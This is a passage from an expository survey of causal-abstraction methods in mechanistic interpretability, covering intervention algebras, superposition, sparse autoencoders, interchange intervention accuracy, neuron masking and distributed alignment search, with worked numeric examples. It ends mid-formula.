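Neurons count as separate parts because they are variables of the low-level model, and setting a neuron's value is a hard intervention. Attention heads count for much the same reason, since each head produces its own output vector and no entry in that vector belongs to another head. A researcher can therefore treat the whole vector as one variable, but has to intervene before the layer adds the heads' outputs together, because afterwards only their sum remains.

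When a feature is a direction in activation space, setting it means moving the activation vector along that direction until its projection has the chosen value. The projection onto a direction of length 1 is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If two directions are at right angles, moving along one does not change the projection onto the other, so both laws hold.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Suppose their directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If we start from (0, 0) and set the first feature to 1 and the second to 2, we reach (−0.71, 2.12) in either order, so the features are separate even though both neurons are polysemantic.

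### Reaching features by a change of coordinates

Directions at right angles are a special case of a change of coordinates, an invertible function that re-expresses activations in new variables. To set one of the new variables, a researcher lets the network compute its activations, translates them into the new variables, overwrites the chosen one, and translates everything back. This operation is an interventional on the original neurons. Geiger and colleagues prove that the interventions produced this way form an intervention algebra, and that the network and its re-described version agree under all of them. They define modular features as variables that can be reached by a change of coordinates and on which interventions form an intervention algebra.

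Their example is a small network that outputs true when both of its inputs are 1. Its two intermediate neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 1 and 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | False |
| 0 and 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | False |
| 1 and 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | True |

The output is true when 1.28 times neuron 1 plus 0.60 times neuron 2 equals 2, a rule that is hard to interpret. Rotating the coordinates back gives two variables that are copies of the inputs, and the output is true when they add up to 2.

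Geiger and colleagues accept any invertible function, not just rotations, because they want their definition to also cover features a network encodes non-linearly. But accepting any invertible function creates problems of its own.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* adds the conditions that the new variables must keep the inputs separate from everything else and must not depend on one another in a loop. A loop can arise when a change of coordinates mixes neurons from different layers. Suppose neuron P copies the input and neuron Q, in the next layer, doubles P. If the new variables are P + Q and P − Q, each depends on the other, although the original network only runs forwards. Changes of coordinates within a single layer avoid such loops. The paper notes that earlier work had used interchange interventions in new coordinates without defining the corresponding notion of abstraction, and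 it supplies that definition.

### Two directions that are not at right angles

The commuting law fails when directions overlap. For example, the directions u = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.866) in a plane are 60 degrees apart. Suppose we start at (0, 0) and try to set each projection to 1 in turn by moving along its direction.

| Order | After the first setting | After the second setting | Projection on u | Projection on w |
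|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, then w | (1, 0) | (1.25, 0.433) | 1.25 | 1 |
| w, then u | (0.5, 0.866) | (1, 0.866) | 1 | 1.25 |

Setting the projection on u and then on w ends at a different point from setting them in the opposite order, because the second setting changes the projection that the first one set. Moving some distance along u changes the projection on w by half that distance, because the projection of u on w is 0.5. The cancelling law still holds, since setting the projection on u twice leaves it at the second value. The bit flip, by contrast, commutes but does not cancel.

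If the directions are independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other, changing coordinates fixes the problem. Every point in the plane can be written in exactly one way as an amount of u plus an amount of w. If these two amounts become the variables, setting both to 1 gives (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.866) = (1.5, 0.866), whichever is set first.

Alternatively, researchers can keep the two projections as the variables. To change the projection on u without changing the one on w, they must then move the vector at right angles to w instead of along u. Setting both projections to 1 then always gives (1, 0.577). Both repairs satisfy the laws but produce different results, so researchers have to find out how the network uses the directions to choose between them. The amounts are the natural choice if earlier layers build the vector by adding multiples of u and w. The projections make more sense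 if later layers read the features by projecting onto those directions.

### Why superposition conflicts with invertible maps

No such repair exists for three features in two dimensions. In the triangle network, the neurons' activations are (0, 0) both when all three features are present at equal strength and when none is. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

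Interventions have the same problem. Suppose the neurons are at (0, 0) and a researcher wants to set C to 0. If no feature is present, the neurons should stay at (0, 0). If all three are present, A and B should remain, so the neurons should move to (0.5, 0.87). An intervention based only on the neurons' values cannot do both, because those values are the same in both cases. The laws for separate variables also require "all three at 1" and "all three at 0" to be different settings, but here they put the layer in the same state.

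Other directions would avoid this collision. If each of the three features is either present or absent, there are only eight combinations, and these can be represented by eight distinct points in a plane. If the strengths vary freely, however, no continuous invertible function can map the three strengths to two numbers. Superposition by definition involves more features than dimensions, so the features of a layer in superposition cannot all be modular features at the same time unless one accepts wildly discontinuous maps.

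*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, by Englberger and Dhami (2025), makes the same distinction using category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the maps between them. The possible joint states of two features at right angles correspond one to one with pairs of separate values, even if the features don't line up with the neuron axes. There is no such correspondence for three features in a plane.

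A researcher can still study some of the features at a time. A and B are independent directions, so the amounts of A and B can serve as coordinates for the whole plane. One unit of C is then −1 unit of A and −1 unit of B, and C has no variable of its own. These two coordinates may be enough for an algorithm with two variables if C is irrelevant to the task.

A network can still work well when it stores features in superposition, because sparse features seldom occur together. But sparsity does not make the features separate, because an intervention algebra has to include every combination of settings, even those the network almost never encounters.

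Setting one feature in a large layer may do little damage. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound on how much vectors of length 1 must overlap. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two features is at least 0.03. Raising one feature by 1 therefore shifts the projection on another by about 0.03, which a network can often filter out. But the squares of the shifts across the other 9,999 features add up to at least 9 on average, compared with 1 for the intended change. Whether this matters depends on how well the network filters out many small shifts at once, so it has to be measured.

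### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover features from superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation vector. In their theory, Geiger and colleagues treat the encoder as a change of coordinates and the decoder as its inverse, which works only if the reconstruction is perfect. In practice it never is, so they classify sparse autoencoders as approximate transformations of the network. Zhang omits this qualification and says that sparse autoencoders can be seen as using bijective, or invertible, transformations, like principal component analysis. Principal component analysis is invertible because it only rotates the axes to line up with the directions in which activations vary most.

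Perfect reconstruction would not be enough either. Every point in the triangle network's plane has exactly one description in which A, B and C have strengths of zero or more and at least one of them is absent. An ideal encoder that always finds this description, paired with a decoder that adds up the directions, would reconstruct every point perfectly. But if an input has A and B at strength 1 and we set C to 1 as well, the decoder puts the neurons at (0, 0). The encoder then finds all three features absent, so adding C has removed A and B.

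If a change of coordinates is invertible, encoding and then decoding must return the original activations, and decoding and then encoding must return the original features, for any combination of feature values. When there are more features than dimensions, the encoder can produce only some of these combinations, and within those the features can't vary independently. A sparse autoencoder can therefore describe a layer very well without providing modular features in the strict sense.

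Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to make features more separate by reducing the overlap between their directions. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on this overlap. They inserted it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, so that all information had to pass through it, and then adapted the model to it. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly from that of a version without the penalty.

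The team then picked 12 features that stood for men's first names and swapped one name for another in 30 problems, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name in 74.9% of cases, compared with 62.2% without any penalty. The rest of the text was also slightly closer to the original, with an overlap score of 0.773 against 0.763. The two weaker penalties gave lower overlap scores than no penalty, so overlap did not rise steadily with the penalty.

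These results suggest that less overlap makes interventions more precise, but, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a person's name does not affect the arithmetic. A harder test would change something that the rest of the calculation depends on. Miller and colleagues also changed the model to suit the features, so the experiment gives little information about how separate the original model's features were.

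Sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis look for features in activations without reference to a particular algorithm, so the features still need to be interpreted. Geiger and colleagues describe two ways to match these features to an algorithm's variables. A researcher can train a probe that selects the few features most closely correlated with a variable, or use interventions to learn which features to include. Other methods, such as learning a rotation, start from the algorithm's variables and search for coordinates that fit them.

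### Other meanings of "modular"

People also call a network modular when its neurons form clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters. This property of the weights is independent of the two laws. In an ordinary MLP, every neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, but a researcher can still set the neurons separately. Conversely, a network could have two unconnected clusters, each storing three features in two neurons, so that the clusters are separate but the features inside them are not. Training with sparse weights, as Gao and colleagues did, makes circuits smaller and easier to trace, but doesn't by itself guarantee that features are separate.

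Miller and colleagues use a third sense of "separate", based on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. This principle holds that a system consists of mechanisms, and that changing one neither influences the others nor gives information about them. An intervention algebra describes how interventions combine, so it doesn't determine whether the mechanisms are related. For example, two neurons with identical incoming weights always have the same value, and anyone who knows one mechanism knows the other, but interventions that set their values still commute.

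A modular part does not need to have one clear meaning either. The ResNet-50 neuron that responds to lipstick and boars satisfies the laws just as well as the one that responds only to chains. In the triangle network, by contrast, feature A has a single meaning but cannot be set independently of B and C. Even when a researcher can set a part and has labelled it, its effects may depend on context. When Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums and fish tanks, the model solved the same problem about a character called Aquaman.

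### Admissible divisions and the right one

Zhang credits intervention algebras with letting researchers decompose a network into interpretable parts. The survey's examples, groups of neurons and attention heads, satisfy the laws of these algebras as long as the groups don't overlap. But the laws don't provide a procedure for finding components, and they don't require the components to be interpretable. They only determine whether a division is admissible, and many competing divisions are.

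In the network with the 20-degree rotation, the test does not single out one set of coordinates. The neurons form an intervention algebra, and so do the rotated-back coordinates and coordinates at any other angle. A different example is an algorithm that has one variable for each input and outputs true when both variables are 1. If the base inputs are 1 and 0 and the source inputs are 0 and 1, taking the second variable's value from the source makes both variables 1, so the algorithm outputs true.

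- In the rotated-back coordinates, the same swap moves the neurons from (0.94, −0.34) to (1.28, 0.60), and the network also outputs true.
- Swapping neuron 2 instead moves them to (0.94, 0.94). The weighted sum is about 1.77, not 2, so the network outputs false.

Both divisions are admissible, but only the rotated-back coordinates match the algorithm, and finding this out required an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues make the same distinction when they call the usefulness of a particular decomposition an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute.

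The laws help rule out bad proposals before anyone runs an experiment. An explanation of a 1,000-dimensional layer that uses 10,000 independently settable variables is wrong whatever the network has learned, at least for continuous maps. Steering two overlapping features by moving along each in turn gives a result that depends on the order, and no algorithm with two separate variables can predict that result without further information.

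Passing the test is weak evidence that a part matters to the network. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. The lowest level requires that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations, and the highest requires that an explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A neuron that is zero on every input satisfies both laws perfectly, but it does not reach even the lowest level because it carries no information.

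## Groups of neurons as variables of an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues pair groups of neurons with variables in an algorithm. By their definition, a group plays the role of its variable when interventions on the two have matching effects. Groups that don't overlap count as separate parts, but that alone doesn't show that any of them plays the role of a variable.

### Pairing groups with variables

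Take a small network whose input is four bits, a, b, c and d. Its output is true if both pairs are equal (a = b and c = d) or both are unequal. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. P is true when a equals b, Q is true when c equals d, and the output is true when P and Q agree. The network has five hidden neurons, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

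- Neuron 1 is ReLU(a − b), and neuron 2 is ReLU(b − a).
- Neuron 3 is ReLU(c − d), and neuron 4 is ReLU(d − c).
- Neuron 5 copies a, but nothing reads it.

The network outputs true when neurons 1 and 2 have the same sum as neurons 3 and 4.

An assignment of parts gives every variable of the algorithm its own non-empty group of low-level variables, and no two groups overlap. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Each group also needs a translation from its values to those of the corresponding algorithm variable. Here, neurons 1 and 2 form the group for P. The values (0, 0) translate to true, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) translate to false. No input produces (1, 1), so it has no translation. Neurons 3 and 4 form the group for Q in the same way, and neuron 5 belongs to no group.

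Researchers can derive these translations by choosing the groups, specifying how the two models' inputs and outputs correspond, and running both models on the same inputs. A group's values on each input then translate to its variable's value on that input. This procedure fails when a group has the same values on two inputs for which its variable differs. For example, neuron 1 alone doesn't carry enough information to determine P, because it is 0 both when a and b are 1, where P is true, and when a is 0 and b is 1, where P is false.

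The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network under an assignment if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. If a researcher sets one or more whole groups in the network, runs it, and translates the result, the values must match those obtained by translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm. This must hold for every intervention that has a translation, and for every variable of the algorithm as well as its output.

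Interchange interventions test this. The table shows the results of giving some of the neurons their values from a source input and giving P, in the algorithm, its value from the same source.

| Base input | Values taken from the source | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 3 and 4 | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | None | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | False | False |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | Neurons 1 and 2, from (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | True | True |
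| (1, 0, 0, 1) | None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | True | True |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | Neuron 1 only, from (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | False | True |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | Neurons 1 and 2, from (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | True | True |

In the second row, the source makes P false, so P and Q agree and the algorithm's answer changes from false to true. The network's answer changes too. In the fourth row, P is false in both the base and the source, so the algorithm's answer stays the same. But the network's answer flips, because moving neuron 1 without neuron 2 makes the unequal pair look equal. Moving both neurons makes the network's answer match the algorithm's. P therefore corresponds to the two neurons together, not to either one alone.

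### From the network to the algorithm in three steps

Geiger and colleagues prove that any assignment of parts is a combination of three operations, which turn the network into the algorithm one step at a time.

1. **Drop variables.** Neuron 5 disappears. If a dropped variable has effects, the variables that feed it become direct causes of the variables that read it.
2. **Merge variables.** Neurons 1 and 2 become one variable with the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so do neurons 3 and 4.
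3. **Merge values.** The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal", and (0, 0) becomes "equal".

The last step is safe only if the merged values have the same effect on everything downstream. In the bit network they do, because the output depends only on the sum, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

An example in the same paper shows how merging can go wrong, although the paper presents it as a success. A network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x and y, as half of ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + x + y. The example merges all values of the first two terms into a single bit meant to record which number is larger, and the algorithm outputs the number the bit selects. The printed rule makes the bit true for every input, but that is easy to repair. The repaired algorithm is right on every input, yet it still doesn't match the network under intervention. Suppose the base input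 is (3, 1) and the first two terms are replaced with their values from the source input (5, 1), which are 4 and 0. The network outputs (4 + 0 + 3 + 1)/2 = 4, but the algorithm outputs 3 because the bit selects the first number. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference between x and y, which one bit can't hold.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Constructive abstraction either holds or doesn't, and in trained networks it rarely holds exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output. Let A(b, s) be the algorithm's output on base b when one variable takes its value from source s, and let N(b, s) be the network's output when the assigned group does the same. For n possible inputs,

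IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1[A(b, s) = N(b, s)],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of base and source, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise.

The bit network has 16 inputs, which make 256 pairs. The table compares three candidates for P, first on all pairs and then on the 128 pairs where the swap changes the algorithm's answer.

| Group assigned to P | IIA on all 256 pairs | IIA on the 128 pairs where the answer should change |
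|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 65.6% | 50% |
| Neuron 5 | 50% | 0% |

Neuron 5 has no effect on anything but still scores 50%, because base and source have the same value of P in half of all pairs. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts no change, and swapping an irrelevant neuron produces none. An IIA of 65.6% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what an irrelevant group would score on the same pairs, or what the score is for only the pairs where the algorithm predicts a change.

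Geiger and colleagues' general definition replaces the plain average with an average over any chosen distribution of interventions, so the same network and assignment can have different scores on different distributions. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. For large networks, researchers can test only a sample of pairs, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the two agree on the rest. IIA compares only outputs, whereas constructive abstraction also concerns the intermediate variables.

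The same paper has a larger hand-built network that compares pairs of shapes instead of bits. Each of four positions holds one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs, and each shape occupies two input neurons. Four hidden neurons compare the first pair and four compare the second. As printed, the formula for the output is positive exactly when one pair is equal and the other is not. This is the reverse of the task, so a positive value has to be read as "false". With that correction, the two groups of four neurons correspond to P and Q. Checking every combination is already laborious, because there are 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and 531,441 combinations in which P and Q take their values from two different sources.

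### The first tests on language models

When Geiger and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2021, they used groups much larger than pairs of neurons. Each group contained all the neurons in the activation vector at one layer and one token position. They tested the BERT model and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. Both models judged whether the logical relation between two sentences was entailment, contradiction or neutral. The sentences came from templates and combined quantifiers such as "every" and "no" with negation and modifiers. The BiLSTM was right on 46% of the test examples, about half as often as BERT.

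The team based the algorithm on the procedure used to label the dataset. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues up a tree until it reaches the relation between the whole sentences. The team tested one phrase at a time, using a simplified algorithm with a single intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases. Replacing this variable's value in the base input with its value from the source input can produce an answer that neither input had. In one example, the base is an entailment and the source is a contradiction, but the answer should be neutral when the base is given the source's phrase relation.

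Testing every location in the network would have taken too long, so they looked mainly at the positions of the words in the phrase. For each location, they took 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs. They did not expect the algorithm to hold everywhere, so they summarized the results with the largest set of examples in which every swap worked in both directions and at least one swap changed the answer. On such a set, the simplified algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

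For almost every phrase, BERT had such a set covering a significant number of the examples, while the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller. The best location for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence's object. Choosing the best location and the largest consistent set after seeing the results makes the algorithm look better than it would on fresh examples. But the BiLSTM's results were selected the same way, so selection alone can't explain the difference between the models. The result doesn't cover examples outside the set or show which of the hundreds of neurons in the vector carried the relation.

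### Finding a group with a learned mask

To choose among individual neurons, a researcher faces a very large number of possible groups. Four neurons have only 15 non-empty subsets, but 1,000 neurons have about 10³⁰¹. *Binary masking* replaces the search through subsets with training. Every neuron gets a number m between 0 and 1, and an intervention sets the neuron to

m × (its value on the source) + (1 − m) × (its value on the base).

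A neuron with m = 1 belongs to the group and takes the source's value, while one with m = 0 keeps its own. Intermediate values let gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, adjust the mask in small steps. By the end, each m should be close to 0 or 1.

In *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger credits the method to Davies and colleagues (2023) and illustrates it with a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the base is 17 + 25 and the carry comes from 30 + 47, the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42. Training uses the algorithm's answers under intervention as labels. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the mask, so that the model also answers 32 after the swap and matches the algorithm on other pairs.

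In the bit network, the correct mask for P is 1 for neurons 1 and 2 and 0 for neurons 3 and 4. Neuron 5's mask value doesn't affect the output, so the training labels alone can't exclude that neuron. Training therefore needs to favor small groups for the mask to select only neurons that matter. Masks also need testing on pairs not used in training, because a mask with thousands of entries may fit peculiarities of the training pairs.

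Geiger and colleagues note that researchers have often used masks to select neurons, but that masks can select other features equally well, such as those produced by a change of coordinates. A mask can only select from the features it is given, so if no neuron separates a variable from the others, a mask over neurons can't separate it either.

### Training chosen neurons to play a role

The reverse approach is to choose the groups first and then train the network to use them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, 2021) call this *interchange intervention training*. For each pair of base and source inputs, they swap the variable's value in the algorithm and treat the resulting answer as the correct label. They then swap the values of the assigned neurons in the network and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to that label. They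 minimize the sum of these errors over the pairs. If the sum reaches zero on all pairs, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example outputs true when two bits, p and q, are both 1. The first hidden neuron holds 0.45p + 0.05q, the second holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the output is true when their sum exceeds 1. The network is right on all four inputs, but the neurons don't behave exactly like copies of p and q. Suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has p = 1 and q = 0. An algorithm that takes p from the source has two ones and outputs true. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs false. In a normal run with both bits equal to 1, the sum exceeds 1 only because of the 0.05q in the first neuron and the 0.05p in the second.

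Each of the two neurons is tested on 16 pairs of base and source, which gives 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. One training step on one failed swap raised the IIA to 100% without changing the four ordinary answers. Among other small changes, the weight of p in the first neuron rose from 0.45 to 0.5012, and that of q in the second from 0.5 to 0.5512. The unwanted weights of 0.05 remained, but they no longer changed any answer.

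A harder test used images of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, if it is between 0 and 3, the answer is the top-right digit. Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer of an image network into quadrants and assigned each quadrant to a variable for the digit in that position. The training images lacked certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, so the network had to generalize to new combinations.

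| Training method | Correct answers on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by swapping quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training, swaps within the same position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchange training, swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Interchange training did best, but only when a digit's activations could move from one position to another, probably because such swaps supply the missing combinations, as the extra images do. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from extra knowledge about the task, and swapping neurons did about three percentage points better than swapping pieces of images. The ordinary network also had an IIA of 88.8% on its training images without being trained for it. Image networks of this type process nearby pixels together, so the quadrants of an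 early layer already represent the four digits separately.

In a task about following commands on a grid, researchers divided a vector of 75 neurons into three blocks of 25 and trained the blocks to hold the size, color and shape of the target object. They trained two more blocks of 50 neurons to hold its vertical and horizontal distance. The share of fully correct action sequences for new combinations involving size rose from 42% to 66%. For movements in a new direction, it stayed near zero, at 0.3%. When the network also had to predict the variables directly from the blocks, these figures rose to 75% and 15%.

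The BERT experiments gave the clearest evidence that a network can answer correctly without dividing the computation among its neurons as intended. On the sentence task, interchange training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the chosen neurons were in the middle layers or later. Training on recombined sentences gave equally accurate answers, but IIA for the same neurons stayed very low. The network trained this way may have computed the phrase relation in other neurons or solved the task with a different algorithm.

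Interchange training shows that groups of neurons can serve as variables when the network is trained to use them that way. It can't identify the units of an already trained network, because it changes the network until the proposed units fit.

### When two variables need the same neurons

Disjoint groups fail when polysemantic neurons help represent two variables that the algorithm keeps apart.

Suppose an algorithm takes two digits, p and q, and outputs 10p + q. A network has two hidden neurons that hold p + q and p − q, and it outputs 5.5 times the first plus 4.5 times the second. This equals 10p + q, so the network's output is always correct. For the base input (3, 4), the neurons hold 7 and −1, and the output is 34. For the source input (5, 1), they hold 6 and 4, and the output is 51. Taking p from the source and q from the base should give 54.

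| Neurons taken from the source | Neuron values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 6, −1 | 28.5 |
| Second only | 7, 4 | 56.5 |
| Both | 6, 4 | 51 |

None of the three possible groups gives 54. Using both neurons transfers q along with p and leaves no neurons for q's group. A coarser algorithm could treat p and q as a single variable, but it would no longer explain how the network keeps the digits apart. Distributed alignment search handles this case by learning new coordinates before assigning them to variables.

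### Learning groups that overlap

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, instead let one neuron belong to several groups. Their method also doesn't need a proposed algorithm, because it learns a small number of intermediate variables, called factors, from measurements of the neurons. Each factor summarizes the influence of some neurons on later ones, and all of this influence passes through the factors.

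For example, suppose there are two factors, F and G. Of three early neurons, E1 feeds only F, E2 feeds only G, and E3 feeds both. Of three later neurons, L1 reads only F, L2 reads only G, and L3 reads both. A researcher who can't see the factors can still learn which early neurons influence which later ones:

| | Influences L1 | Influences L2 | Influences L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Yes | No | Yes |
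| E2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| E3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

E1's row lists exactly the neurons that read F, E2's row lists exactly those that read G, and E3's row combines the two. One can therefore recover the factors from the rows that don't contain any smaller row. This depends on the *anchor assumption* that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that reads only from it. Saulus and colleagues prove that under this assumption the division into factors is unique, apart from their order. They don't need to know in advance which neurons are the anchors.

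A factor's values are harder to determine than its connections, because relabeling the values and adjusting the neurons' mechanisms to match changes nothing observable. When the factors are linear functions of the neurons, the only such relabelings are changes of scale and shifts.

The anchor assumption is weaker than constructive abstraction, which requires every neuron assigned to a variable to be an anchor. It allows polysemantic neurons such as E3, and a researcher can still use E1 to change F without directly changing G. Setting E3 alters how the network computes both factors without setting either to a value, so in the theory it corresponds to an interventional on the factors, not a hard intervention.

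However, in the network with p + q and p − q, both neurons carry both digits, so there are no anchors. The triangle network has none either, because neuron 1 takes part in all three features and neuron 2 in two of them. A neuron can't be an anchor of this kind for two factors, so there can never be more factors than neurons. The method therefore works when neurons share some meanings, but not when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

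To learn the factors, Saulus and colleagues train a model to predict each neuron from the factors that feed into it. Training constraints rule out causal loops, enforce the anchors and keep the number of connections small. They first tested this on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, and compared the learned factors with the true ones by correlation. The correlation averaged 0.83 across 13 settings in which at least one of the steps into and out of the factors was linear. When both steps were nonlinear, it was about 0.63, although a measure that also detects nonlinear relations gave 0.70 to 0.79.

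The average correlation of 0.83 is less impressive when compared with a baseline that mixes the factors together with a random rotation. In the six settings where the team tested this baseline, the mixed factors still had correlations between 0.58 and 0.70, while the unmixed factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93. The method therefore identifies the individual factors better than a random mixture does. All these systems were built to satisfy the anchor assumption. The theory also assumes that one knows the true number of factors, which is rarely the case for a real network.

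The team then applied the method to five small networks trained to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person might do this by checking whether the number is even and whether the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost perfectly accurate. The researchers recorded all 96 neurons, both on ordinary inputs and while setting single neurons to new values. They then learned up to three factors and compared the factors with concepts the task might require and, as negative controls, with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11.

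On a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1 and allows for nonlinear relations, the relevant concepts averaged 0.72 and the controls 0.07. The scores for single concepts are more mixed:

| Concept | Best association with a learned factor |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 |

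Even the three highest scores average only 0.58, so it is safer to rely on the individual scores than on the overall one. The individual scores are good evidence that the networks represent whether a number is even. Divisibility by 6 is the answer itself, so any accurate network has to represent it somewhere. The digit sum scored about as well as divisibility by 5, so the results don't support the idea that the networks add up the digits. Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may use another strategy, perhaps one that works only for numbers below a million. If so, a low score reflects a wrong guess about the algorithm rather than a failure of the method, but we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

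The comparison with concepts is also correlational, like a probe. It measures whether a factor varies with evenness, not whether setting the factor to "even" makes the network treat an odd number as even. The team leaves such steering experiments to future work.

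## Directions shared by many neurons: distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an algorithm's variables in directions of a layer instead of groups of neurons. It can therefore handle variables that share all their neurons, such as two digits p and q in a layer that holds p + q and p − q. DAS learns a rotation of the layer that gives each variable its own coordinates and tests these coordinates with interchange interventions.

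### Swapping a neuron and swapping a direction

The AND network of Geiger and colleagues shows the difference between the two kinds of swap. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Neuron 1 holds 0.94p + 0.34q and neuron 2 holds −0.34p + 0.94q, so both are polysemantic. The network then recovers p and q from these values and returns true when p + q = 2.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). An algorithm that takes p from the source and keeps q from the base gets p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs true. The table shows what the network does.

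| Taken from the source | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Decoded inputs | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 and 1 | 1 | False |
| Neuron 1 | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.88 and 1.32 | 2.20 | False |
| First rotated coordinate | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 and 1 | 2 | True |

Swapping neuron 1 changes both decoded inputs and puts the layer in a state that no ordinary input produces. Swapping the rotated coordinate changes only p and puts the layer in exactly the state it has for the input (1, 1). The neuron swap matches the algorithm on 13 of the 16 base and source pairs, an IIA of 81%, and the coordinate swap matches it on all 16.

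The failure also occurs when the network uses a threshold instead of requiring a sum of exactly 2. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAS, uses a version that rotates the inputs the other way and outputs true when the two neurons add up to more than 1.8. There, the same swap of neuron 1 gives a sum of 1.54, so the output is again false when it should be true.

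The swap in the last row of the table is a *distributed interchange intervention*. Let h_b and h_s be the layer's activation vectors on the base and the source. Let R be a matrix whose rows are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles. The intervention replaces h_b with

h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b).

The term in brackets is the difference between the source's and the base's projections onto the chosen directions, and Rᵀ converts that difference back into neuron values. Everything at right angles to the chosen directions stays as it was in the base.

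The same operation solves the problem of the two digits, where the network outputs 5.5 times the first neuron plus 4.5 times the second. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are 1.41p and 1.41q. The base (3, 4) has coordinates 4.24 and 5.66, and the source (5, 1) has 7.07 and 1.41. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives 7.07 and 5.66, which correspond to neuron values of 9 and 1. The output is then 5.5 × 9 + 4.5 × 1 = 54, the answer that swapping whole neurons could not produce.

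### Learning the rotation

In these examples we know the right rotation because someone built the network around it. For a trained network, DAS has to find it:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates, k, that each of the algorithm's variables will get. In a transformer, the researcher also chooses a token position.
2. The search starts from an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing lengths or angles.
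3. The network runs on a base and a source. The matrix rotates both activation vectors, the source's values replace the base's in the k coordinates, and the inverse matrix rotates the result back. The network then finishes its run on the base.
4. The algorithm runs on the same base with its variable taken from the same source, and its output becomes the label.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix so that the network gives this label a higher probability. The network's weights stay frozen.
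6. After training on many pairs, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

With one variable, the training loss is

L(R) = Σ CE(N_R(b, s), A(b, s)),

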